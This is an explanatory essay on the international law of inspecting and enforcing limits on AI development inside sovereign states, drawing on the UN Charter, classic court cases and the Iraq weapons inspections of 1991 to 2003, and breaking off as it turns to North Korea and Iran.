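# International access to and enforcement against AI development within sovereign states

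## Consent, domestic jurisdiction and the powers of the Security Council

International access to AI development means letting inspectors acting for an international body or other states into the places where a country's companies or agencies build AI systems. Enforcement means making the developers change what they are doing or stop. No treaty yet gives anyone either power over AI, so the relevant law is mostly older and more general: the United Nations Charter, a handful of international court decisions, and the practice of weapons inspections.

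International law gives inspectors no general right to enter a data centre, a building full of the specialised chips that train AI models, if the country's government refuses, even when other governments suspect that a developer there is training something dangerous. Whether anyone may lawfully press the government to admit the inspectors depends on what it agreed to beforehand and on what the UN Security Council, the fifteen-member body responsible for international peace, is willing to order.

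### What access would involve

A host government would object to some kinds of access more than others. Entering the building would let inspectors count racks and examine the power supply and cooling, and so roughly estimate the maximum computing power, or compute, at the site. Access to the chips would let them compare serial numbers with sales records. Access to model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned in training, is far more sensitive because anyone who copies them has the model. Inspectors might settle for testing the model without taking a copy.

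Training records show how much compute and what data and code a developer used for a model. They are probably the best evidence of whether a project crossed a limit, but they also contain many trade secrets. Staff can explain what the records leave out, but they are subject to the host state's law and may have good reason to keep quiet.

A state's consent to one form of access does not imply consent to others. An inspector allowed to walk through the building but not to open the records would learn little beyond the existence of a large computer. Unlike enriched uranium, model weights can also be sent abroad over a cable, so a right to visit one site is worth less for AI than for nuclear material.

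### What the Charter protects

Article 2(1) of the Charter bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members, so a small state's refusal of access has the same legal force as a large one's. Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. A member that sent soldiers to break into a data centre in another state, or struck it with a missile, would violate Article 2(4) unless the Security Council had authorised the attack or the member could show self-defence.

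Article 2(7) of the UN Charter denies the United Nations any authority to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", meaning those that international law leaves each state free to decide for itself. It also frees members from any duty to submit such matters to settlement under the Charter. The article restrains only the organisation, though people often read it as a shield against all foreign interference. A government that intervenes in another state's domestic matters breaches Article 2(4) if it uses force, and otherwise the customary rule of non-intervention.

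The principle of domestic jurisdiction in Article 2(7) of the UN Charter does not "prejudice the application of enforcement measures under Chapter VII", the part of the Charter under which the Council may order sanctions or authorise force. A government that faces such a measure cannot object that its AI policy is a domestic matter. This exemption covers only enforcement measures. Article 34 lets the Council investigate situations that might endanger peace, but it belongs to Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, so the exemption does not cover investigations under it.

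### How a domestic matter becomes an international one

The Charter does not list the matters that count as domestic. The usual starting point for identifying them is *Advisory Opinion No. 4* (1923), which the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, gave to the League of Nations. The University of Melbourne's case summary, *Advisory Opinion No. 4 (Nationality Decrees issued in Tunis and Morocco)*, describes the dispute. In November 1921, France and the local authorities in its protectorates of Tunis and Morocco issued decrees that gave French nationality to people born there if they had a parent who was also born there and was subject to the protectorate's French courts. Some of these people were British subjects. Britain objected, France refused arbitration, and Britain took the matter to the League's Council. France replied that nationality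 was solely a domestic matter, on which the League's Covenant barred the Council from making any recommendation.

The Court agreed with France that nationality belonged in principle to the reserved domain, but held that this dispute did not. Whether a matter lies solely within a state's jurisdiction is "an essentially relative question", and the answer depends on the development of international relations. A state may have accepted obligations towards others that restrict its discretion, in which case the dispute becomes international as regards the states entitled to invoke those obligations. Britain relied on treaties of 1856 with Morocco and 1875 with Tunis, which France thought had lapsed. Settling that disagreement required interpreting international law, and the Court considered this enough to take the dispute out of the domestic sphere.

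Nationality law later changed as the Court had foreseen. Laura van Waas, cited by the University of Melbourne, argued in 2012 that international standards now significantly restrict the freedom states had in 1923, above all through the duties to avoid statelessness and discrimination.

A state that has accepted no rule about training AI models can treat a training run as a domestic matter. If it then joins a treaty that caps the compute used for training, a dispute over the cap is an international matter between it and the other parties. States outside the treaty gain no rights under it.

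The opinion should be applied to the Charter with care because the two texts it would connect differ. The Covenant protected matters "solely" within domestic jurisdiction, while the Charter protects those "essentially" within it and drops the Covenant's reference to international law as the test. A government could therefore argue that AI remains essentially domestic even after a treaty regulates one part of it. The Court also stressed that it was deciding only the nature of the dispute, so France might still have had the right to issue the decrees.

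### Enforcement on foreign soil

Even when a dispute is clearly international, other states may not send their own officials into the state concerned to settle it. The classic authority is the Lotus case of 1927 (judgment reproduced by WorldCourts). In August 1926 the French mail steamer Lotus cut the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt in two on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities asked the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore to give evidence, then arrested him. A criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds. France argued that Turkey could not try a foreigner for an act outside its territory unless a rule of international law gave it the right to do so.

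The Permanent Court rejected that argument and found for Turkey on its president's casting vote. The court said that a state may not exercise its power "in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it, but that within its own territory a state has wide freedom to apply its laws to people and acts abroad. Lawyers still use this distinction. Enforcement jurisdiction, the power to carry out the law by acts such as searches and seizures, normally stops at the border. Turkey could try Demons because it had arrested him in Turkey.

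A government may therefore pass a law about models that foreign companies train abroad, and fine those companies if they have assets within its reach, but it may not send its police to search the foreign data centre. The phrase "in any form" matters because inspectors could reach much of what they would want over a network. States have not settled whether an official who logs in from abroad and copies training records exercises power in the country where the servers are.

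The Lotus judgment also helps the refusing government by stating a general principle that the rules of international law come from the free will of states, so restrictions on their independence cannot be presumed. Later treaties reversed the outcome for ship collisions, and many lawyers find the principle too favourable to states. The judgment's ban on enforcement abroad has held up much better.

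### Coercion, armaments and promises

In 1986 the International Court of Justice decided Nicaragua's case against the United States, which had armed and trained the contra rebels and had mines laid in Nicaraguan ports. The Court defined prohibited intervention as intervention that bears on matters a state may decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy, and that uses coercion to influence the choice. Force is the clearest form of coercion, whether a state uses it directly or by supporting armed groups. The Court's summary, *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, records a vote of twelve to three that American support for the contras broke the rule of non-intervention.

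The judges also found, by the same majority, that American flights over Nicaragua had violated its sovereignty. These included high-altitude reconnaissance flights, which suggests that observation alone can be unlawful if the observer enters national airspace. Satellites pass above that airspace, which is one reason states rely on them and on other national technical means, the tools for watching a country from outside its territory.

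The International Court of Justice treated economic pressure more leniently in Nicaragua v. United States (1986). It noted that a state need not continue trade relations longer than it sees fit unless a treaty or some other specific obligation requires it to. Under this judgment, a country that stops selling AI chips to another is probably acting lawfully, provided it has no such obligation. The Court held, for example, that the 1985 American trade embargo on Nicaragua broke the two countries' friendship treaty.

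In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice considered a US complaint that Nicaragua was arming itself excessively. The court found the complaint irrelevant because international law limits a state's armaments only through rules the state has accepted "by treaty or otherwise", a principle it said applies to all states without exception. AI is not generally an armament, and the judges were not considering it. But if even limits on missiles require a state's acceptance, it is hard to see how international law could limit the training of a commercial model without similar acceptance. The words "or otherwise" leave room for custom and, arguably, for Security Council decisions that UN members have agreed in advance to obey.

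Nicaragua's new leaders told the Organization of American States in 1979 that they planned free elections. In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice saw nothing to prevent a state from binding itself on such a domestic question, but it found that this pledge was political and created no legal duty. Even a legal duty would have been owed to the organisation, which alone could monitor it, and the United States could not have used force to secure it. The declarations about AI that governments make at international summits are mostly political pledges of the same kind. A rival state cannot claim a right to monitor compliance with a pledge that is not legally binding or that was made to someone else.

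### Three ways in

A state can consent to a single visit. The government invites a team, chooses the dates and the rooms the team will see, and can end the visit at any time. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights visited Nicaragua by such an invitation and wrote two reports. These visits are useful when the host wants to show that it has nothing to hide, but of little use otherwise.

A state that consents in advance by treaty gives up some of its choice over whether to admit inspectors. It accepts inspections before anyone suspects it of a particular violation, usually because the other parties accept them too. If it later refuses entry, it breaches an obligation and can no longer claim that the matter is domestic. But it still physically controls access. A treaty right of entry is a legal claim against the state, and inspectors carry no weapons to enforce it. The other parties can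 complain, withdraw benefits, or take the matter to the Security Council.

States have been selective about the international controls they will accept in advance. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, recalls that the United States, Britain and Canada proposed in 1946 to give an international organisation exclusive control of atomic power, from the raw materials to the operation of power plants. The Soviet Union distrusted the plan and rejected it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), created eleven years later, rested on a more modest bargain in which states would share the peaceful uses of the technology and accept checks that they were not using it for anything else. Chesterman proposes a similar agency for AI and concedes that limits on dangerous uses would depend on the choices of states as well as on enforcement. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because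 the IAEA could offer reactors and know-how in return for access, and it is not obvious what an AI agency would offer to a state whose companies already lead.

The remaining possibility is to act without consent, and there are few lawful ways to do so. States have claimed a right to act alone in self-defence, or have argued that countermeasures or necessity excused their actions. The Security Council has broader power. Strictly speaking, this power also rests on consent, since every member accepted the Charter when it joined, but that consent is so general that a government may face an order it never imagined and strongly opposes.

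### How the Council could order the door open

In Article 24 of the UN Charter, members give the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and agree that it acts on their behalf. The same article requires the Council to act in accordance with the Charter's purposes and principles, which sets some legal limit on what it may order. In Article 25, members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions, whereas the General Assembly can only make recommendations on peace and security.

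Before using its Chapter VII powers, the Council must find under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. For a data centre, the relevant finding would be a threat to the peace, a term the Charter does not define. Council members would have to agree that a training run, or the refusal to let anyone examine it, threatens international peace. That political judgment is probably the hardest step on the legal side.

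The Council can then act in stages. Under Article 40 it can call on the parties to comply with provisional measures, such as suspending a training run while talks continue. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force, such as interrupting economic relations, transport, and postal, telegraphic and radio communication, or breaking diplomatic ties. It does not mention inspection, but it says only that the measures "may include" these examples, and the Council imposed inspections on Iraq under Chapter VII. An embargo on chips would easily fit the text. An order to cut a data centre's international connections might also fit, as an interruption of communication.

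If the Council considers that non-military measures would be inadequate, or have proved so, Article 42 allows it to take action by air, sea or land forces. Under Article 43, members were to place troops at its disposal through special agreements, each subject to domestic ratification. No state has concluded one, so the Council has no forces of its own to send to a data centre. Instead, it authorises states to use force, and each state decides whether to do so.

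Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member state's obligations under the Charter prevail over conflicting obligations under any other international agreement. A government under a binding Security Council order to admit inspectors could not refuse on the grounds that an investment treaty required it to protect the developer's secrets.

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a Security Council decision on anything but procedure needs nine of the fifteen votes, including those of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, which holds the Soviet Union's seat, the United Kingdom and the United States). Any permanent member can therefore veto a decision by voting against it, though by long practice an abstention does not block one. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council decides on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI or Article 52(3), so a permanent member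 may vote on enforcement under Chapter VII even when it is a party to the dispute.

The veto is close to decisive for AI, because the United States and China are home to most of the frontier companies and either could veto an order to inspect a data centre on its own territory or that of a friendly state. The Security Council has the legal power to act against an unwilling state, but in practice it can use that power only against states that have no veto and no permanent member willing to cast one for them.

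### The treaties on AI that exist

If the Security Council is unlikely to act, much depends on what states have accepted by treaty, which so far is very little. The Council of Europe (2026), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It counted 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026. Irish Tech News reports that the first signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl, does not list China among the parties.

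Signing the convention does not yet bind a state to its terms. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from members of the Council of Europe, as BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

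The convention grants no right of inspection, so it does not let foreign or international inspectors into a developer's premises. Each party reports to a conference of the parties on what it has done, and creates or names domestic bodies to oversee compliance. The convention also excludes national defence, allows parties to exempt activities that protect their national security, and mostly does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. A dispute over an unreleased frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, could therefore easily fall outside it.

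For private companies, which do most frontier AI development, states can also choose whether to apply the convention's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the latter when it signed in May 2025, according to a declaration on Overheid.nl.

Other international texts on AI are weaker still. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Oweke, who formerly negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, surveys the resolutions, principles, summits, regional laws and the Framework Convention. He finds that all of them suffer from limited scope, exclusivity, the lack of an enforcement mechanism, or some mixture of these. The UN has recently created a scientific panel to gather evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to host debate.

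### Does human rights law already impose a duty?

Some lawyers think states have accepted more than this list includes. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges every state to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. Experts disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is, but they generally accept that the probability is above zero, and more than a third of AI researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a disaster this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Druzin and colleagues regard the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, as a general principle of international law. It holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay may do irreversible harm. They combine it with the right to life, which requires states to protect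 people as well as to refrain from killing them, and conclude that states must act before the science is settled.

The right-to-life half of the argument is the stronger one. Human rights bodies have long held that a state must protect life against foreseeable threats from private actors, and a company that trains a dangerous model is a private actor. But experts disagree so widely about the size of the risk that it is much less clearly foreseeable than the danger from a polluting factory or a known violent offender. The argument therefore relies on the precautionary principle, which may not be strong enough to support it. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact legal contours are still debated, and a government relying on the Lotus judgment would reply that restrictions on its independence cannot be presumed from a principle whose content is in dispute. They could answer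 that Lotus also recognises generally accepted usage as a source of law, so a state could be bound without having signed anything on AI. They would then have to show that states treat precaution as binding outside the environmental field, and there is little state practice on AI so far.

If states do have a duty to regulate AI development, each government would still have considerable choice about how to meet it. A state with a licensing law and a competent regulator could claim to have done so while refusing entry to all foreign inspectors. The duty would help inspectors in one respect, because under the reasoning of the Nationality Decrees opinion, a state bound by it could no longer claim that the safety of its AI projects concerned nobody else.

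A state's breach of a human rights duty to regulate AI would not give foreign inspectors a right to enter its facilities. In the Nicaragua case, the United States had accused Nicaragua of violating human rights. The International Court of Justice answered that where treaties protect those rights, the protection takes the form of the monitoring arrangements in the treaties themselves, and that force could not be the appropriate method to ensure respect for human rights. A state that neglected its duty to regulate AI would have to answer to the committees and courts whose authority it had accepted, which work mainly by reading reports and hearing complaints.

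## Iraq, 1991 to 2003, where the Security Council imposed inspections

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove it out in early 1991. The Security Council then ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and to admit inspectors to verify this. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the order bound Iraq whether or not its government agreed. Iraq is the fullest example of what the Council can demand of a state that does not want inspectors, and of how such a state can resist.

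The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected Iraq from 1991 to 1998, and its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), did so from November 2002 to March 2003. The IAEA carried out the nuclear inspections in both periods.

### What the Council ordered

The Council set its terms in *Resolution 687 (1991)*, passed on 3 April by twelve votes to one, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. Iraq had fifteen days to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and any material usable in nuclear weapons. The terms also covered research and development facilities, so Iraq could not keep a laboratory just because it had not yet produced a weapon. Inspectors would visit the declared sites and any others UNSCOM designated. Iraq then had to hand over its chemical and biological items to UNSCOM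 and destroy its missiles under UNSCOM's supervision, while the IAEA took exclusive control of the nuclear material.

Iraq obstructed some of the first inspections, and in August the Council spelled out the inspectors' rights in *Resolution 707 (1991)*, this time unanimously. Iraq had to give them immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access to any area, facility, equipment, record or means of transport they wanted to inspect. It had to answer their questions fully and let them fly aeroplanes and helicopters anywhere in the country. It could not move or destroy relevant material before the inspectors arrived. Iraq also lost ownership of the nuclear items due for destruction or removal. It had to stop all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, agriculture and industry, a much stricter limit than the Non-Proliferation Treaty places on its members.

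In Resolution 715, of October 1991, the Council approved plans for monitoring Iraq's industry and laboratories, with no end date, so that it could not rebuild what the inspectors had destroyed. The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Three Thousand and Twelfth Meeting* (1991) records a long protest by Iraq's ambassador, Abdul Amir al-Anbari. He objected that the UNSCOM plan covered civilian sites as well as military ones, that inspectors could enter and leave Iraq without its approval, and that UNSCOM could revise the plan's annexes without asking the Council first. He also objected that Iraq would need permission for some kinds of medical research. He called the plan a new type of occupation and warned other countries that they might be next. The British ambassador, Sir David Hannay, replied that Iraq had only itself to blame for the attention to civilian industry,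 since it had named its nuclear weapons programme "Petrochemicals Project Number 3". All fifteen members then voted in favour.

Any AI inspectorate would face a stronger version of al-Anbari's objection, because nearly all the equipment that could train a dangerous model also has ordinary commercial uses.

### Whether Iraq consented

Under resolution 687, a formal ceasefire would take effect once Iraq officially notified the UN that it accepted the terms. Iraq did so on 6 April 1991 in a letter from its foreign minister, who called the terms unjust and an assault on Iraq's sovereignty. The coalition had just defeated Iraq's army and still had troops on Iraqi soil.

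Iraq formally accepted resolution 687, but it hardly had a free choice. Its acceptance was a condition of the ceasefire, but its duty to admit inspectors did not depend on it, because Iraq was already bound as a UN member. The resolution was not a treaty. The Peace Agreements Database's *UN Security Council Resolution 687* classes it as a "unilateral document" and names the Council as the only party. Even if it had been a treaty, the pressure on Iraq would not necessarily have made it invalid. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by force in violation of the UN Charter, and the Council had authorised this war.

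Resolution 715 is a clearer test because Iraq rejected it. According to the United Nations chronology of UNSCOM's work, the government called the monitoring plans unlawful in October 1991, said it was not ready to comply, and did not accept them until 26 November 1993. The Council treated Iraq as bound throughout. Although long-term monitoring did not legally require Iraq's consent, the inspectors could do little without it. In the summer of 1993 Iraq was still refusing to let them install cameras at two missile test stands, and UNSCOM (1994) declared the monitoring system provisionally operational only in October 1994, almost a year after Iraq accepted the plans.

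The UN also sought Iraq's agreement on some practical matters. In May 1991 the two sides exchanged letters on the status, privileges and immunities of UNSCOM and its staff. The United Nations (2000) later published the letters in its Treaty Series, like any other international agreement.

### Refusals and standoffs

The first serious confrontation came in June 1991, when a joint UNSCOM and IAEA team tried to intercept vehicles carrying calutrons, machines that enrich uranium using magnetic fields. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots in the air to keep the inspectors back. The inspectors later obtained the equipment and supervised its destruction.

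In September a team found a large collection of documents on Iraq's attempts to acquire nuclear weapons. Iraqi officials confiscated some of them. When the inspectors refused to give up a second set, the officials would not let them leave with it, and the team spent four days in the car park. Iraq gave way after the Council's president threatened enforcement action by its members.

In July 1992 Iraq kept UNSCOM inspectors out of the Ministry of Agriculture for about three weeks. UNSCOM had reliable information that the building contained archives on banned weapons. The Council's president called the refusal a material breach of resolution 687, and Iraq eventually let a team in. According to the United Nations chronology, evidence in the building was consistent with items having been removed during the delay. An AI developer could delete its training records in far less than three weeks.

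In January 1993 Iraq refused to let UNSCOM fly its own aircraft into the country and made incursions into the demilitarised zone on the Kuwaiti border. The Council's president twice warned of serious consequences. French, British and American aircraft then attacked sites in southern Iraq, and Iraq told UNSCOM its flights could resume.

UNSCOM achieved a good deal despite the obstruction. By June 1994 it had destroyed large quantities of chemical warfare agents and production equipment. In July 1995, after UNSCOM had assembled what it considered irrefutable evidence, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme but denied putting the agents into weapons. It withdrew that denial the next month, when General Hussein Kamel, who had been in charge of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq blamed him for hiding information and handed over many documents that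 it said he had stored on a chicken farm. Inspectors had by then spent more than four years in the country with some of the widest powers ever given to an international body, but they still learned a great deal because of his defection.

### The presidential sites and the bombing of December 1998

UNSCOM increasingly investigated the organisations it suspected of concealing weapons, some of which also protected Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein. In June 1996 Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM, agreed special procedures for sites Iraq considered sensitive, but the concealment continued. In September 1997 inspectors waiting to enter one of these sites filmed people moving files, burning documents, and dumping ash into a nearby river.

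That autumn Iraq declared a new category of presidential sites off limits and demanded that UNSCOM's American staff leave the country. The Council responded by banning travel by the Iraqi officials responsible for obstruction. Iraq expelled the Americans the next day. Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekeus, withdrew most of the remaining staff. Russia negotiated their return a week later, but Iraq still refused access to eight presidential sites.

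Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, went to Baghdad in February 1998 while the United States and Britain were preparing to bomb. He returned with a memorandum in which Iraq promised unrestricted access and UNSCOM agreed to respect Iraq's legitimate concerns about security, sovereignty and dignity. A special group would enter the eight sites under separate procedures, and it completed its first visits by early April. The Council endorsed the memorandum in resolution 1154 and threatened the "severest consequences" for any violation, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*.

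The agreement broke down over what Iraq would receive in return. In August the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told Butler to certify to the Council that Iraq had met its disarmament obligations. Butler said he could not, and two days later Iraq halted its cooperation on disarmament and demanded an end to the oil embargo. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that on 31 October Iraq stopped all of UNSCOM's work, including the monitoring it had allowed until then.

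Iraq backed down in mid-November 1998, when American and British air strikes were imminent. On 15 December Butler reported that it was still not cooperating fully. He then withdrew his staff, and from 16 to 19 December the United States and Britain bombed Iraq without a new resolution. Iraq refused to have the inspectors back afterwards. Later accounts often state wrongly that Iraq had expelled them that December.

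### Espionage

Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and in October 1997 it demanded that UNSCOM stop using a U-2 "spy plane" supplied by the United States. UNSCOM had no satellites or agents of its own and could not easily find hidden weapons without help from governments that had them. According to a PBS chronology, the United States lent UNSCOM the U-2 in the summer of 1991, and many people regard the loan as the start of UNSCOM's reliance on national intelligence agencies.

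Those agencies' involvement went well beyond aerial photographs. In early 1999 American newspapers, citing US officials, reported that American agents had worked undercover on inspection teams and that American intelligence had hidden equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system to listen to the Iraqi military. Scott Ritter, an American who had led many of UNSCOM's searches before resigning in August 1998, described how an eavesdropping operation meant to uncover Iraqi concealment had come under American control. Butler denied allowing anyone to use UNSCOM for spying. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials, but it is fairly strong because they were confirming something that embarrassed their own government.

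Some of the eavesdropping had a legitimate purpose. UNSCOM needed to know how Iraqi security units moved documents and equipment ahead of an inspection. But the same intercepts could show how those units protected Saddam Hussein, which would be useful to a government planning to bomb Iraq or overthrow him. A rule limiting inspectors to the information their mandate requires would not solve this problem, because that information could serve both purposes.

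The spying did not release Iraq from its obligations to the Council, but it gave Iraq much better grounds for complaint and made it difficult for other governments to defend UNSCOM. The risk of spying would probably be even greater with an AI inspectorate, because the people best able to examine a frontier model mostly work for its developer's competitors or for governments that want the model themselves.

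### A new commission and a final opportunity

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC under resolution 1284, with China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstaining. The organisational plan that UNMOVIC (2000) submitted to the Council provided for UN staff who took no instructions from any government, whereas UNSCOM had relied on staff lent by national governments. The resolution also offered to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated, but Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for nearly three years. It agreed to readmit inspectors only in September 2002, when the United States was openly preparing for war.

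The Council set the conditions for the inspectors' return in resolution 1441, which it passed unanimously on 8 November 2002. It decided that Iraq was in material breach of its obligations and offered it a "final opportunity" to comply. Inspectors gained the same access to presidential sites as to all others, ending the special procedures of 1998. Several of the other terms were already in an American draft, which the business magazine MEED summarised in *Main points of US draft resolution*. Inspectors could enter any site, including those underground, and choose whether to interview people inside or outside Iraq. False statements or omissions in Iraq's declarations, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach, which the inspectors would report to the Council "for assessment". Governments later disagreed bitterly over what "for assessment" meant.

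### What the inspectors did and found

Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002, with much better access than in the 1990s. *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq* (Cortright, Millar and colleagues, 2003) counted more than 350 on-site inspections in the first two months and described access as unfettered. In February 2003, UNMOVIC reported that it had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, all without notice, and that Iraq had provided prompt access in virtually every case (document reproduced by the Acronym Institute).

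The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* gives the final inspection totals, drawing on UNMOVIC's thirteenth quarterly report. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which inspectors had never visited before. The IAEA carried out 237 at 148 sites, 27 of them new to inspectors, bringing the total to 968 inspections in about sixteen weeks. The inspectors asked for private interviews with 54 Iraqi scientists but held only 14.

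UNMOVIC decided that the Al Samoud 2 missile exceeded the permitted range and supervised the destruction of about 70. It also found 231 illegal missile engines, a few empty chemical warheads, and a bottle's worth of a chemical used to make mustard agent. But neither commission found weapons or programmes on the scale that the American and British governments had described. The United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003) summarises the final briefing by Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman, who reported no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its programmes. The IAEA reached the same conclusion on nuclear weapons.

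But Blix could not declare Iraq disarmed, because it had never properly accounted for everything it once possessed. Iraq said, for example, that it had destroyed and buried 157 bombs built to carry biological agents. Excavations accounted for 128 of them. This lent some support to Iraq's account, but the excavations could not show how much biological agent Iraq had produced or destroyed. Blix warned against assuming that an item existed merely because it was unaccounted for. He also thought it was up to Iraq to produce the missing items or convincing evidence that they were gone.

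The US-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, only scattered old munitions. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme, but that Saddam Hussein had hoped to rebuild some capabilities once sanctions ended.

The inspections and sanctions had therefore worked much better than the governments that went to war believed. Iraq's case also shows how hard it is for a state to prove that it no longer has something, particularly after lying about it and secretly destroying the evidence. Proving that no copy of a model's weights survives would be even harder, since a copy takes up almost no space and leaves nothing to dig up.

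### Did the old resolutions authorise the war?

The United States and Britain invaded on 20 March 2003, two days after the inspectors left, having failed to win support for a further resolution. Britain's legal case relied on the revival argument. In resolution 678 of November 1990, the Council had authorised states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" to uphold its resolutions and restore international peace and security in the area. Britain argued that resolution 687 had suspended this authority without ending it, and that a material breach of the ceasefire terms revived it. Since the Council had found Iraq in material breach in resolution 1441, and Iraq had not taken its final opportunity to comply, Britain held that states needed no new permission.

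The wording of the resolutions gives the argument some support. In resolution 687 the Security Council affirmed thirteen earlier resolutions, including 678, "except as expressly changed". The Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation into the war, points to resolution 707, where the Council described the ceasefire resolution as having provided the conditions essential to restoring peace in the region. In resolution 1441 the UN Security Council (2002) recalled that the ceasefire was to be based on Iraq's acceptance of its obligations. The argument also had a precedent in January 1993, when allied aircraft attacked Iraq after the Council's president had announced a material breach. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, then Secretary-General, said the raids had a mandate under resolution 678.

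Critics replied that the Council had authorized force to liberate Kuwait, which the coalition had done twelve years earlier. The ceasefire took effect when Iraq gave notice that it accepted the terms of resolution 687, and those terms do not provide for the ceasefire to lapse if Iraq later broke them. In paragraph 34, the Council decided that it would itself take any further steps needed for implementation. This is hard to read as leaving individual states free to restart the war whenever they judged Iraq to be in breach.

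The legal dispute in 2003 centred on Resolution 1441, which required inspectors to report any failure by Iraq to comply and the Council then to meet to consider the situation. The British and American governments took this to mean that the Council had to discuss the situation but did not have to make a further decision before force could be used. France, Russia and China had voted for the resolution on the understanding that it contained no automatic permission to use force, and the American ambassador had told the Council that it contained no "hidden triggers". Lord Goldsmith, the British Attorney General, advised on 7 March 2003 that a second resolution would be the safest legal course, though a reasonable case could be made for using force without one. Ten days later he told Parliament that the authority to use force had revived.

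Most international lawyers who have written on the war reject the argument that Iraq's breach revived the authority to use force, and the objections to it are stronger than the case for it. Even if a breach could revive that authority, it seems the Council should decide whether the breach was serious enough, and in 2003 it was plainly unwilling to do so. The episode may also make future inspections harder to agree on. A government that votes to find another state in breach of an AI agreement, intending only to send inspectors, now has reason to fear that others will treat its vote as permission to attack.

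### What the inspections depended on

The Council could impose such wide powers in 1991 largely because Iraq had lost a war. Iraq had few allies after invading Kuwait, foreign troops were in the country, and it needed a ceasefire. Al-Anbari told the Council six months later that Iraq regretted accepting resolution 687, but by then its government had little chance of undoing it.

The inspectors also needed a united Council. Resolutions 707, 715 and 1441 all passed unanimously, and Iraq often gave way when it faced all the permanent members together. This unity weakened during the 1990s. In a survey of the Council's responses to Iraqi obstruction, the Washington Institute observed that the Council had not found Iraq in material breach since 1993 and had become more timid as its members divided. By 1998 Iraq could hope that Russia, France or China would soften the response to a refusal.

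Sanctions were a clumsy incentive for Iraq to cooperate. Under paragraph 22 of resolution 687, the ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament, so any permanent member could keep the ban in place by refusing to agree. Iraq complained as early as October 1991 that one or two states with a veto were holding it hostage. In 1997 the American Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should be lifted if Iraq complied on weapons. This gave Iraq less reason to comply. The sanctions also caused ordinary Iraqis severe hardship, which made other governments less willing to maintain them.

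The threat of force produced access several times, including the inspectors' return in 2002. Using force had mixed results. The limited raids of January 1993 restored UNSCOM's flights, but the bombing of December 1998 was followed by almost four years without inspections. The invasion of 2003 ended UNMOVIC's work in Iraq while Blix still had questions to resolve.

None of the leading AI countries is in a position like Iraq's in 1991. A smaller state that hosts data centres but buys its chips abroad would be more exposed to sanctions, because an embargo could stop it from expanding or replacing its hardware. But the Council would have to agree on the embargo and offer credible conditions for lifting it, and the chips already in the country would keep running during negotiations.

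## North Korea and Iran, where treaty inspections were refused

Unlike Iraq, which admitted inspectors because the Security Council ordered it to, North Korea and Iran had agreed to inspections by treaty before anyone formally accused them of a violation. Both later refused access to places the inspectors considered essential and claimed they had the right to do so.

### What a state agrees to

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five states as nuclear powers. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state's safeguards agreement with the agency sets out the details, and is usually based on a model known as INFCIRC/153.

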